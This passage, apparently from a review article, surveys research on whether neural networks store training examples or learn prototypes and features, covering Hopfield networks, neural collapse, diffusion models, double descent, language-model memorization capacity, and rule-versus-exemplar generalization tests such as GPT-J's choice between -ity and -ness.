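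The energy function alone also does not determine whether a network learns prototypes or features. Zhen, Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Unsupervised prototype learning in an associative-memory network*, trained a network with n = 2 and 500 adjustable memories on 20,000 noisy copies of 20 hidden patterns. Its task was to model the examples without labels. The memories formed 20 groups, each resembling one of the hidden patterns, even when 45% of the units in each example had flipped. With such clearly clustered data, a network can learn prototypes at the same value of n at which Krotov and Hopfield's network learned features.

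### Classifiers whose instances become identical

A form of merging also occurs in deep networks that classify images. Researchers often keep training these networks after they stop making errors on the training images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) examined the last layer of activations during this later phase of training. They found that the activations for images of the same class drew closer and closer to their average, until the differences within a class were negligible. They call this neural collapse.

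Suppose the classifier has learned from 1,000 dogs, all of which now produce the same activations at one layer. Adding up a new dog's similarity to each of them gives 1,000 times its similarity to their average. At that layer, an exemplar model and a prototype model would therefore make the same predictions if every class had the same number of examples.

But the instances merge for a different reason than in a Hopfield network, which adds up patterns regardless of any task. The classifier has to give every dog the same label, so differences between dogs do not help it. If it also had to identify each individual dog, it would need to keep some of those differences. Earlier layers may still distinguish the images, so collapse in the last layer does not mean that the network has lost all item-specific knowledge. The finding also concerns training images, so it does not show that a new dog will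 produce the same activations.

Later work has tried to find when collapse is the best solution. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that it occurs in wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a result that it is globally optimal in ResNets and transformers, two common kinds of deep network, when they are trained with such penalties. However, *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) cites a 2024 paper that questions whether collapse across several layers is optimal, given that training also favours weights with few independent directions.

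### Diffusion models between copying and inventing

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, offer a case with no class labels. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat training such a model as storing images in an associative memory and generating an image as an attempt to recall one. If the model perfectly fitted its training images y¹, y², …, its energy would be

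E(x) = −(1/β) log[exp(−β|x − y¹|²) + exp(−β|x − y²|²) + …],

where β increases as the noise decreases. The part in square brackets is a total similarity to stored instances, much like the one in Nosofsky's model, except that it uses squared distance.

For two training examples at −1 and +1 on a line, the energy has a single minimum at 0, halfway between them, when β is below 0.5. Above 0.5, this splits into two minima, which move towards the examples as β grows. Like the sensitivity in Nosofsky's model, β determines whether the best match is near the individual examples or at a point between them.

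By the end of the process, the noise is almost gone and β is very large, so a model that fitted this formula exactly would nearly always return a copy of a training image. A trained model's ability to produce new images must therefore come from fitting the formula imperfectly. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) similarly describes generalization as a failure to store all the data points as memories.

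Pham and colleagues first trained models on points from a circle. With two points, the model's energy minima were at those points. With nine, some minima appeared where there was no training point. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring.

They then trained models on four collections of images, including handwritten digits, clothes and churches, using 38 training-set sizes for each. They classified each generated image by looking for close copies:

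| type of image | close copy in the training set? | close copy among the generated images? |
|---|---|---|
| memorized | yes | yes |
| spurious | no | yes |
| generalized | no | no |

When a model repeatedly generates an image that was not in its training set, this suggests a new attractor. One model repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve, although its training images showed shirts with two sleeves or none. As the training set grew, memorized images became rarer and generalized ones more common, while spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes.

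The boundaries between these types depend on how close a match counts as a copy and on how many images the model generates. Pham and colleagues set the cut-offs at gaps between two clear peaks in the distribution of distances. Generating up to twice as many images did not change the overall pattern. Their evidence from Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, is weaker because it consists of a few hand-picked examples.

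It is also unclear what the spurious images contribute. The unseen examples in the work of Kalaj and colleagues were mixtures of features, but Pham and colleagues do not claim that the spurious images are mixtures of training images. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a newer paper on the same transition, states that it does not prove that spurious states cause generalization.

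The circle also shows why merging instances into one pattern is sometimes the wrong way to generalize. The average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle. A model that stored only this average would miss what the points have in common, which is their distance from the centre.

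## When networks stop storing data points and start learning features

As a Hopfield network is trained on more examples, its stable states can change from the examples to the features that make them up. Henighan and colleagues found a similar change in networks trained by gradient descent. They used the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had trained on unlimited data, but trained it on a limited dataset instead.

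### Ten thousand features in two dimensions

Each example x was a list of 10,000 feature strengths, and each feature was absent with probability 0.999. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues scaled every example to length one. The model again compressed the list into m hidden activations, h = Wx, and computed ReLU(Wᵀh + b) as its reconstruction of the list. In the main experiments m was 2, so the researchers could draw every feature and every example as an arrow on a page. With small training sets, the model learned a data-point feature for each of the T training examples. The arrows for these examples pointed to the corners of a regular polygon with T sides, while the arrows for the features looked disordered.

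Suppose, for instance, that five examples have no active features in common and that their arrows form a regular pentagon, each with a length of about 1.2. An arrow's dot product is 1.45 with itself, 0.45 with each of its two neighbours and −1.17 with each of the other two. These numbers determine how strongly each example's features appear in the output. If the bias b subtracts 0.45 from each, the results are 1, 0 and −1.62. The ReLU turns the last into zero, so the model returns the right example exactly.

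With unlimited numerical precision, this works for any number of such examples. But the arrows have to get longer as the corners get closer together, from a length of 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for thirty and 22.5 for a hundred.

To follow the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues measured the dimensionality of each training example:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / [(ĥᵢ · h₁)² + (ĥᵢ · h₂)² + … + (ĥᵢ · h_T)²],

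where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length one. An example that shares its direction with no other has a dimensionality of 1. In a polygon with T corners, each example has 2/T, so five examples have 0.4 each and a hundred have 0.02. The same formula gives the dimensionality of a feature if the columns of W replace the hidden vectors.

With small training sets, the examples' dimensionalities followed 2/T and the features' dimensionalities were low. From about 5,000 examples onwards, five features had high dimensionalities and formed a pentagon, while the model largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and test loss rose before it fell again, although more data normally reduces it. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent.

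The change is easier to see in the geometry than in the loss. A model that always returned zeros would have a test loss of 1, and the bump reached only about 1.01. Five features account for 0.05% of an average example, so recovering all five perfectly would reduce the loss only to 0.9995. Henighan and colleagues also found double descent in models with more than two hidden dimensions. In models with four, longer training made the bump larger, and very strong weight decay removed it.

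The middle range suggests that a network can stop storing examples before it has learned what generates them. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports exact results showing this in simple linear models. When the number of examples becomes comparable to the number of input dimensions, memorization vanishes and separately trained models start to produce similar outputs. At that point the models may not have recovered the main factors behind the data, which they learn in a separate, sharp transition.

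### How often a feature has to appear

The paper's web page includes replications and extensions by other researchers. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three ranges of training-set size, but with different boundaries. Features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss in the middle range reached 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, also found double descent using a tenth as many features, each ten times as common. It also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

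Jermyn tested two explanations for when features appear. The first was that weight decay eventually prevents the arrows from growing long enough to keep the examples apart. If so, stronger weight decay should make features appear earlier, but it made no difference. The second was that a model can identify a feature only after it has appeared several times in different combinations. Jermyn varied how common the features were, and models learned them once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, so a feature that occurs in one example in a thousand would require about 10,000 examples. The rule was less exact in models with more hidden dimensions.

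Jermyn also repeated some examples within a large training set. When one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, it occupied one corner of the pentagon and features occupied the other four. With more than five repeated examples, the model stored five of them and no features. The same two dimensions can therefore hold both stored examples and learned features, but each leaves less room for the other.

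A rough argument shows how many repeats an example needs. Let N be the number of features, p the probability that a feature is present, and A its typical strength. A feature appears in about Tp examples, so learning it reduces the total loss by about ATp. An example contains about Np features, so storing one that appears R times reduces the loss by about RANp. Storing the example is the better use of a direction when

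R > T/N,

up to a constant factor. The simulations were noisy, but for larger values of T/N the dividing line was at about 0.4 T/N. When T/N was low, models needed more than T/N repeats. By this argument, how common the features are makes no difference, because p cancels out.

### Looking for stored digits

Researchers rarely know what features a real network uses, but they do know its training examples. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, therefore looked for stored examples in a network with 512 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Olah's measure takes the direction v in which an example stands out most from the others:

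D*ᵢ = the largest value of (v · hᵢ)² / [(v · h₁)² + (v · h₂)² + …].

An image has a D* of 1 if some direction is active only for that image. Most images had similar values, but a few, which tended to be oddly drawn, had values almost 100 times higher. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, gives reasons for doubt. Hobbhahn obtained a similar curve, but its shape was almost the same in a network with random weights, which could not have memorized anything. The images also ranked in much the same order in both networks. A high D* may therefore show mainly that an image is unusual. Images that the trained network had failed to learn should have had low values, but Hobbhahn found them throughout the range, and somewhat more often among the high values.

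Networks that learn to remove noise from images give more direct evidence of storage. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) proves that when training examples are sufficiently distinct, such a network can learn weights in which individual columns store single examples. A stored image then produces hidden activity concentrated in a few units, a "spiky" pattern that the paper uses to detect memorized images.

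### Examples with nothing in common

Each example in the toy experiment has about 10 of the 10,000 features active. Two examples share 0.01 features on average (10,000 × 0.001²), so about 99 pairs in 100 have nothing in common, whereas two dogs share many features. The experiment shows that a network can give examples their own directions. Because the data contain no classes, it does not show whether those directions would capture what a class has in common. Henighan and colleagues chose these conditions to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

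One reader questioned whether the data-point solution was a failure to generalize. The reader argued that when there are fewer examples than features, describing the data by its examples is the simpler hypothesis, and the training data don't reveal that a different process generated them. Olah replied that in this setup only the model with generalizing features did better than chance on new examples, but accepted that other processes could produce similar small datasets and favor a different solution. Olah's case for the setup rests on an intuition that natural data contain many very sparse features.

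An experiment with clustered examples could help settle this. Suppose there are five classes, each with ten characteristic features, and each member has each of its class's features with probability 0.8. Two members of a class then share 6.4 features on average. If all active features are equally strong, a model with only five directions could use them in several ways:

| what the five directions stand for | share of a new member's squared length recovered |
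|---|---|
| the average pattern of each class | 80% |
| one stored member of each class | 60% |
| five of the 50 features | 10% |

The figures assume that the model assigns the new member to the right class and makes no other errors. With so few directions, the best solution is a prototype for each class, which is neither a data-point feature nor a feature that several classes share. Henighan and colleagues did not try clustered data. Researchers could track the dimensionality of class averages as the training set grows, to see whether prototypes form after the model stores examples and before it learns separate features. They could also test the model on new combinations of features from two classes, which it should handle badly if it has only prototypes.

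### Invented words in classes

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, came closer to such an experiment. They trained small language models on artificial languages in which words belonged to classes. In the first language, any of 50 M-words could precede any of 50 N-words, and any of 50 P-words could precede any of 50 Q-words. The models saw each pair at most once in training, and some pairs not at all.

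Wang and colleagues averaged the input vectors of all the words in class M and gave the models this average as if it were a word. Psychologists would call it a prototype, since no training text contains it. Early in training, the models predicted a word from class N after it. As the input moved along the line from the class M average to the class P average, their predictions also changed gradually from class N to class Q.

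After long training, the largest model no longer treated the M average, the centre of the class, as an M-word. It still retained some of what it had learned about the class, since it gave N-words a high probability after real M-words, even in pairs that were not in its training data, though that probability had fallen.

The second language had strings of six words, each from a class of ten. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits with no information about the language, and 20.9 bits given the classes and their order. Any further saving on training strings must come from information about those particular strings. All three models first approached 20.9 bits on both training and new strings. The smallest stayed close to that level, but the largest later needed fewer bits for training strings and more for new ones.

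This is good evidence that a network can learn classes without first storing examples, but the task strongly favoured that outcome. Knowing the classes saves 14.5 bits per string, while knowing exactly which combinations of the five main words had occurred would save only one more bit, because half of all possible combinations were in the training set. The models also had no weight decay, and adding it might have limited the later memorization.

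### How much a language model can store

A network may switch from storing data points to learning features because it runs out of storage capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* They used unintended memorization, which is the information a model contains about its particular training data, as opposed to the process that produced the data. They estimate it by comparing the bits needed to encode an example using the trained model with the bits needed using a reference model that has only general knowledge. The fewer bits the trained model needs relative to the reference, the more it has memorized.

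Random strings contain nothing general to learn, so training models on them measures the maximum amount of data the models can store. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random string of 64 symbols, each with 2,048 possible values, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 such strings.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text. Double descent began when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Their explanation is that a model that can't store every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalize.

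This explanation differs from Jermyn's, in which a network starts to learn a feature once that feature has appeared often enough in its training data. The two explanations don't necessarily conflict, because Jermyn's models had too few dimensions for nearly all of their features and Morris and colleagues used real text. Wang and colleagues show that models learn classes early in training. This does not contradict the result on dataset size, because they follow a model through its training on a fixed amount of data, while that result comes from comparing models trained on different amounts.

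A network's capacity can also vary. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work on stored facts that measured 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers.

Song and Ye trained these models on division modulo a prime number, in which answers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Large models often show "grokking" on such tasks, meaning they answer the training questions correctly long before they can answer new ones. For the prime 113, the training set held half of all possible questions, and memorizing the answers would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated that a model with about 55,000 parameters could store this much. Some models with ample capacity generalized immediately,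 which suggests that spare capacity is not enough to cause memorization.

Speed predicted the outcome better. Song and Ye measured how long each model took to learn the division task and how long it took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Larger models memorized faster, and grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing became as quick as generalizing. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48% too high. A network with room to store every answer may therefore still learn a rule, because it can learn the rule faster than it can memorize the answers.

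*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study a network during grokking on addition modulo 53. The autoencoders detected many overlapping features while the network was memorizing, and the number of features fell sharply when it began to generalize. This resembles the change from data points to features in the toy models, except that it happened during training on a fixed dataset. However, the number of features does not show what each one represented.

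### Removing weights that few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorized data from general abilities in the weights of larger models. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a particular direction. Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorized examples, because small changes to the weights can destroy an exact memory.

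Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose one example is very sensitive to a direction, with a curvature of 100, and 999 others are not sensitive to it at all. The average curvature is only 0.1. If all 1,000 examples have a curvature of 1 in another direction, the average there is 1. As in the added-trace memories, what many examples share adds up and outweighs what is peculiar to one.

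To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activations a entering each weight matrix and the gradients g at its output. They averaged the products a aᵀ and g gᵀ to get the matrices A and G. Each pair of an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A defines a component u vᵀ of the weights, and the product of their eigenvalues approximates its curvature. The researchers then removed the components with the lowest curvature from a few layers.

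They first tested this on an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10% of its training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could evidently still classify most of the mislabelled images correctly from what it had learned in general, but the memorized labels had been overriding this.

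The language model was OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters. Given the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of memorized passages, it originally completed the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases. The edit reduced this to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings, exact completion fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

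| task | performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy changed little on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on the least common, such as a company's chief executive. We would expect this if common relations use shared weights and rare ones depend on weights of their own.

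Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may have memorized sums, or may have a precise procedure for arithmetic that little other text requires. Low curvature therefore identifies weights that few inputs use, and those weights could encode a general rule as well as stored data points.

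The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler method, which removed components with small singular values, worked about as well on this language model. The evidence therefore supports the separation between shared and specialised weights more strongly than it supports curvature as the best way to find it.

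### Why rare members may need to be stored

Removing memorized data can lower a model's accuracy when a class contains rare kinds of member. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats a class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as a species of bird photographed from a particular angle. A few subpopulations are common but many are rare, so some will appear exactly once in a large training set.

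Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes one hairless dog, and nothing in the other photographs leads the learner to label it a dog. Memorizing its label will help with later photographs if hairless dogs make up one in every few thousand, but not if nothing like this one appears again. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorize the useless examples as well to get the useful ones right.

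Feldman defines the memorization of example i as

(probability of the correct label after training with example i) − (probability after training without it).

If the network recognises the hairless dog 95% of the time after training on its photograph and 10% of the time otherwise, the value is the difference, 0.85. An ordinary Labrador would have a value near zero, because the network could learn to recognise it from photographs of other Labradors.

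Not memorizing can greatly increase a learner's error rate. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

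This argument holds only if stored examples affect how the network responds to similar new ones, which Feldman calls coupling. A data-point feature would help with the next hairless dog only if it responded to similar animals as well as exact copies. It would then work like a hidden unit in Kruschke's ALCOVE, which stores an instance and generalizes from it. So memorization in Feldman's sense is compatible with generalization within a subpopulation.

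The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical conditions apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features may also help a network by letting it combine them, even if they never occurred together.

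A learner needs to memorize less when it has many similar examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) proves that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner with only a few examples must retain an amount of information about them proportional to the number of dimensions in the data. This minimum shrinks as examples are added, and the paper extends the result to clustered data.

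Diffusion models show a similar pattern within a single dataset. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that as the training set grows, memorization disappears first where examples are close together and last where they are far apart. A model trained on dogs could then blend many examples to generate a Labrador but still copy its only photograph of a hairless dog.

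## How trained networks treat items they have never seen

In 1958 Jean Berko asked children for the plurals of invented words such as "wug". They answered "wugs", a form they could not have memorized. Researchers now give similar "wug tests" to networks, which often do well. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that language models applied word-formation rules to new words about as reliably as people did.

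A correct answer for an unseen item rules out simple recall, but it rarely shows which of the three views is right. Suppose a network must turn the invented adjective "friquish" into a noun. Real adjectives in -ish, such as "selfish", form nouns in -ness, so a rule that adds -ness after -ish gives "friquishness". A store of separate instances gives the same answer because the most similar adjectives in it all take -ness. A sum of their traces also gives this answer, as does a feature that detects the ending -ish. The views make different predictions only when some of the known cases closest to a new item break the general pattern.

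### Naming a green circle

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built a test from such items. Suppose that green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner has to name a green circle, which it has never seen. Its training examples depend on the condition:

| condition | training examples | answer from a rule | answer from exemplars |
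|---|---|---|---|
| cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

Dasgupta and colleagues define a rule as a decision based on as few features as possible. Under partial exposure, the feps include both a diamond and a circle, so shape cannot determine the name and the simplest rule uses colour. A learner that compares whole objects has no clear preference, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the purple circle, which is a fep.

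The cue-conflict condition measures something else. Colour and shape predict the name equally well there, so the answer depends on which of them the learner picks up more easily. The two biases are

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy under partial exposure.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the second measure on models whose methods they knew. A linear classifier showed no exemplar bias, and a model based on similarity to training points showed a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones had more exemplar bias.

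They then trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" in place of shape. In cue conflict it was right only 19.7% of the time, because it learned the word more easily than the sentiment. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained the word. Under partial exposure, some training reviews contained the word, all with the same label, and accuracy fell to 30.1%. The network relied on the word even though sentiment alone could have classified every training review. A learner that gave the two properties equal weight would have scored about 50%, so the 30.1% reflects both biases.

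Image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities also had an exemplar bias, even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn. Network size made no difference. One network had to recognize blond men as male without having seen any in training. It succeeded 60% of the time when its training photographs included blond women, and 75% of the time when they did not. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that standard networks were feature-biased and exemplar-based.

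### Examples in the weights and in the context

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can use information stored in its weights during training and information in its current input, or context. The context may contain examples, but it does not change the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, applied the partial-exposure test to both kinds of information.

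In one experiment, the labels stayed the same throughout training, so small transformers could store them in their weights. They classified an unseen combination of features entirely by the feature that predicted the label. In another experiment, the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformers had to rely on 12 labelled examples in the context. They chose the two competing labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

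The result for weights differs from what Dasgupta and colleagues found in other kinds of network, and neither paper explains the difference. The result also does not rule out stored instances. In Medin and Schaffer's context model, suppose that a mismatch in colour or shape has a similarity of 0.2 and that both names are equally common in training. The probability of calling the green circle a dax is then 0.83 in the zero-shot condition and 0.63 under partial exposure. If the learner has come to ignore shape, as Kruschke's ALCOVE could, the probability is 0.83 in both conditions. The exemplar bias disappears, although every instance is still in memory. The test measures how many features influence a decision, and stored instances can produce the same result as a rule if the learner attends to the right features.

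Chan and colleagues also tested language models, describing items with words for colours and shapes and labelling them with nonsense words. A model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on the predictive feature in its context. Smaller models did so less, and one with a billion parameters behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. Small transformers could learn to use rules in context if their training sequences required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that text provides similar training, because language contains many patterns that depend on only a few features.

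Tests of models released since 2022 still find a mixture of generalization by similarity and by rules. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used the number game, in which a player sees numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, generalized in both ways. Given two numbers far apart, such as 15 and 70, it found a rule that covered both, as people did. When it saw only one number, it mostly kept to that number, whereas people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to sets such as the multiples of five.

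Very small transformers tend to memorize what is in their context. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) compared several ways of encoding the same information in the context, and all of them led to memorization. The paper connects this result with the exemplar bias that Chan and colleagues found. It also cites 2024 work in which transformers about the size of GPT-2 did arithmetic by analogy with similar cases. The researchers had left whole regions of the arithmetic table out of training, and a rule would have worked equally well in those regions.

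### Two hundred invented adjectives

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) looked for natural cases where rules and exemplars lead to different predictions. English has two common endings for turning adjectives into nouns, -ity and -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity, and those in -ish take -ness. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending, as in "sensitivity" and "seriousness".

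The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives with each of these four endings. They studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text is public, so they could check that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in it. They measured which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability, averaging the results over 12 prompts.

They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler models fitted to the same training text. The rule model starts from pairs such as "selfish" and "selfishness" and merges what they have in common into more and more general rules. For a new word, it applies the most reliable rule that fits. The exemplar model is Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, which stores all the pairs and picks the ending whose adjectives have the greatest total similarity to the new word. Each model came in two versions. One counted word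 types, so that every word counted once, and the other counted tokens, so that every occurrence of a word counted separately. The table gives the percentage of choices on which each model agreed with GPT-J:

| ending | invented example | rules, types | rules, tokens | exemplars, types | exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
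| -ive | cormasive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, the regular endings do not separate the models. For the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens comes closest to GPT-J.

The models can predict different endings for an invented word such as "pepulative". The rule model predicts -ity because its most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive. The exemplar model that counts each word once also predicts -ity, since 88 known adjectives in -lative take -ity and only 27 take -ness. But "manipulative" is especially close to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The exemplar model that counts every occurrence therefore predicts -ness, as GPT-J did.

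Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples rather than by rule, but their results give this only moderate support. For -ive, the best exemplar model agrees with GPT-J more often than the best rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about 1.3 adjectives out of 50, and the paper does not mark the difference as significant. For -ous, the difference is 4.6 points and is significant. In both classes, the exemplar model that counts types matches GPT-J worse than any other model, so the results favor only the exemplar model that counts tokens, not exemplar models in general. Even that model disagrees with GPT-J on about three adjectives in ten, compared with about five for guessing.

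### Frequent words and rare words

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument uses words that were in GPT-J's training text. Across 48,995 real adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun form that was more common in that text 89.5% of the time. The figure was still 84.2% for adjectives ending in -ive, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun form. GPT-J must therefore have retained a good deal of information about particular words.

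A large language model could still use rules for the regular classes of adjectives. The preprint *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the most plausible rules, which form nouns with -ness from adjectives ending in -ed, -ing, -ish and -less, and with -ity from those ending in -able, -al, -ar and -ic. In traditional theories, speakers do not store what a rule produces, so the frequency of a regular noun should not matter.

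The test used adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurred in the training text. GPT-J's confidence was the difference between the two nouns' log probabilities. In every class and with every prompt, GPT-J was more confident for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred at most 10 times. Frequency had the largest effect in the classes that varied most between -ity and -ness, and this variability accounted for 75% of the variance in the size of the effect.

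This is good evidence against a rule that stores none of its results. But a learner with explicit knowledge of classes could show the same pattern if it also kept a record for each word. Suppose it estimates the share of -ness for a word as

(n × share for this word + m × share for its class) / (n + m),

where n is how often the noun has occurred, and m is larger when the members of the class are more alike. For a word that has only ever taken -ness, the odds of -ness over -ity are then:

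| class | share of -ness in the class | m | odds after 5 occurrences | odds after 200 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 99% | 100 | 104 to 1 | 299 to 1 |
| variable | 40% | 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 34 to 1 |

On a logarithmic scale, the extra occurrences raise confidence by 23% in the uniform class and multiply it by almost nine in the variable one. Frequency matters in both classes, but more in the variable one, as it did for GPT-J.

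Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) argues, using GPT-2 as a test case, that transformers do something similar when they estimate how probable a word is in a particular context. They rely more on evidence from that context when the context is common, and more on evidence from other contexts when words tend to behave alike across contexts. Frequency effects therefore show that GPT-J has item-specific knowledge, but not whether it also represents the class.

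### Counting words or counting occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English to choose between the nouns. For the variable endings, the table shows how often each model agreed with the choice that most people made:

| model | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|
| exemplars, types | 76% | 64% |
| rules, types | 72% | 56% |
| exemplars, tokens | 70% | 52% |
| rules, tokens | 68% | 52% |
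| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

People's choices were closest to the exemplar model that counts each word once. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people ignore how often they have met a word when they generalize from it, but that frequency affects how GPT-J and GPT-4 generalize. When frequency counts, a single common noun, "manipulativeness", can outweigh dozens of rarer ones in the choice of a noun form for the made-up adjective "pepulative".

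GPT-4 agreed with people on only 22 of the 50 adjectives in -ive and 20 of those in -ous, which is no better than guessing. But the researchers could not obtain its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun, so its figures are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's. The volunteers were also highly educated, while much of GPT-J's training text is informal writing from the web, so the two may have learned from different vocabularies.

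A comparison using real words supports the same conclusion. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" fairly familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people rated those with recognizable parts as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities. Probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, however.

### Inside the network

A network could match an exemplar model perfectly without storing exemplars separately, since a memory of summed traces can return the same answers as MINERVA 2. Conversely, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, found that simulated learners with no class-level knowledge could be mistaken for learners of abstractions. They also doubt that knowledge of a class and knowledge of its members can always be separated in distributed weights.

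Misra and Kim took a middle position after their work with invented words in BERT, proposing that abstraction arises through compressed exemplars. Their test sentences shared no words with the sentences that introduced the invented words, so BERT could not have relied on familiar phrases. Their position also fits GPT-J, because its weights clearly retain much about individual words without listing them. In both models, though, such compression is hard to distinguish from learning features. To tell them apart, researchers must find which part of a new word's representation determines the network's response.

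*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines how language models choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on sound, not spelling, as in "a university" and "an hour", but models trained on text never hear the words. In three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Kim and Lee looked for a direction in the word vectors that separated words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They found it using about 9,000 words and parts of words whose first letter matched their first sound, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It correctly classified 41 of 41 exceptions in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

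They then removed this direction from all the vectors and trained a second classifier on what was left. In cross-validation, its accuracy was no better than chance, so the information seems to lie along a single direction. (In Llama the second classifier still got 73% of the exceptions right, but there were only 41 of them.)

To test whether the models use the direction, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial words for each model. They drew a random vector z with the same average and the same pattern of variation as the vectors of real words. If d is the direction, scaled to length one, the new word's vector was

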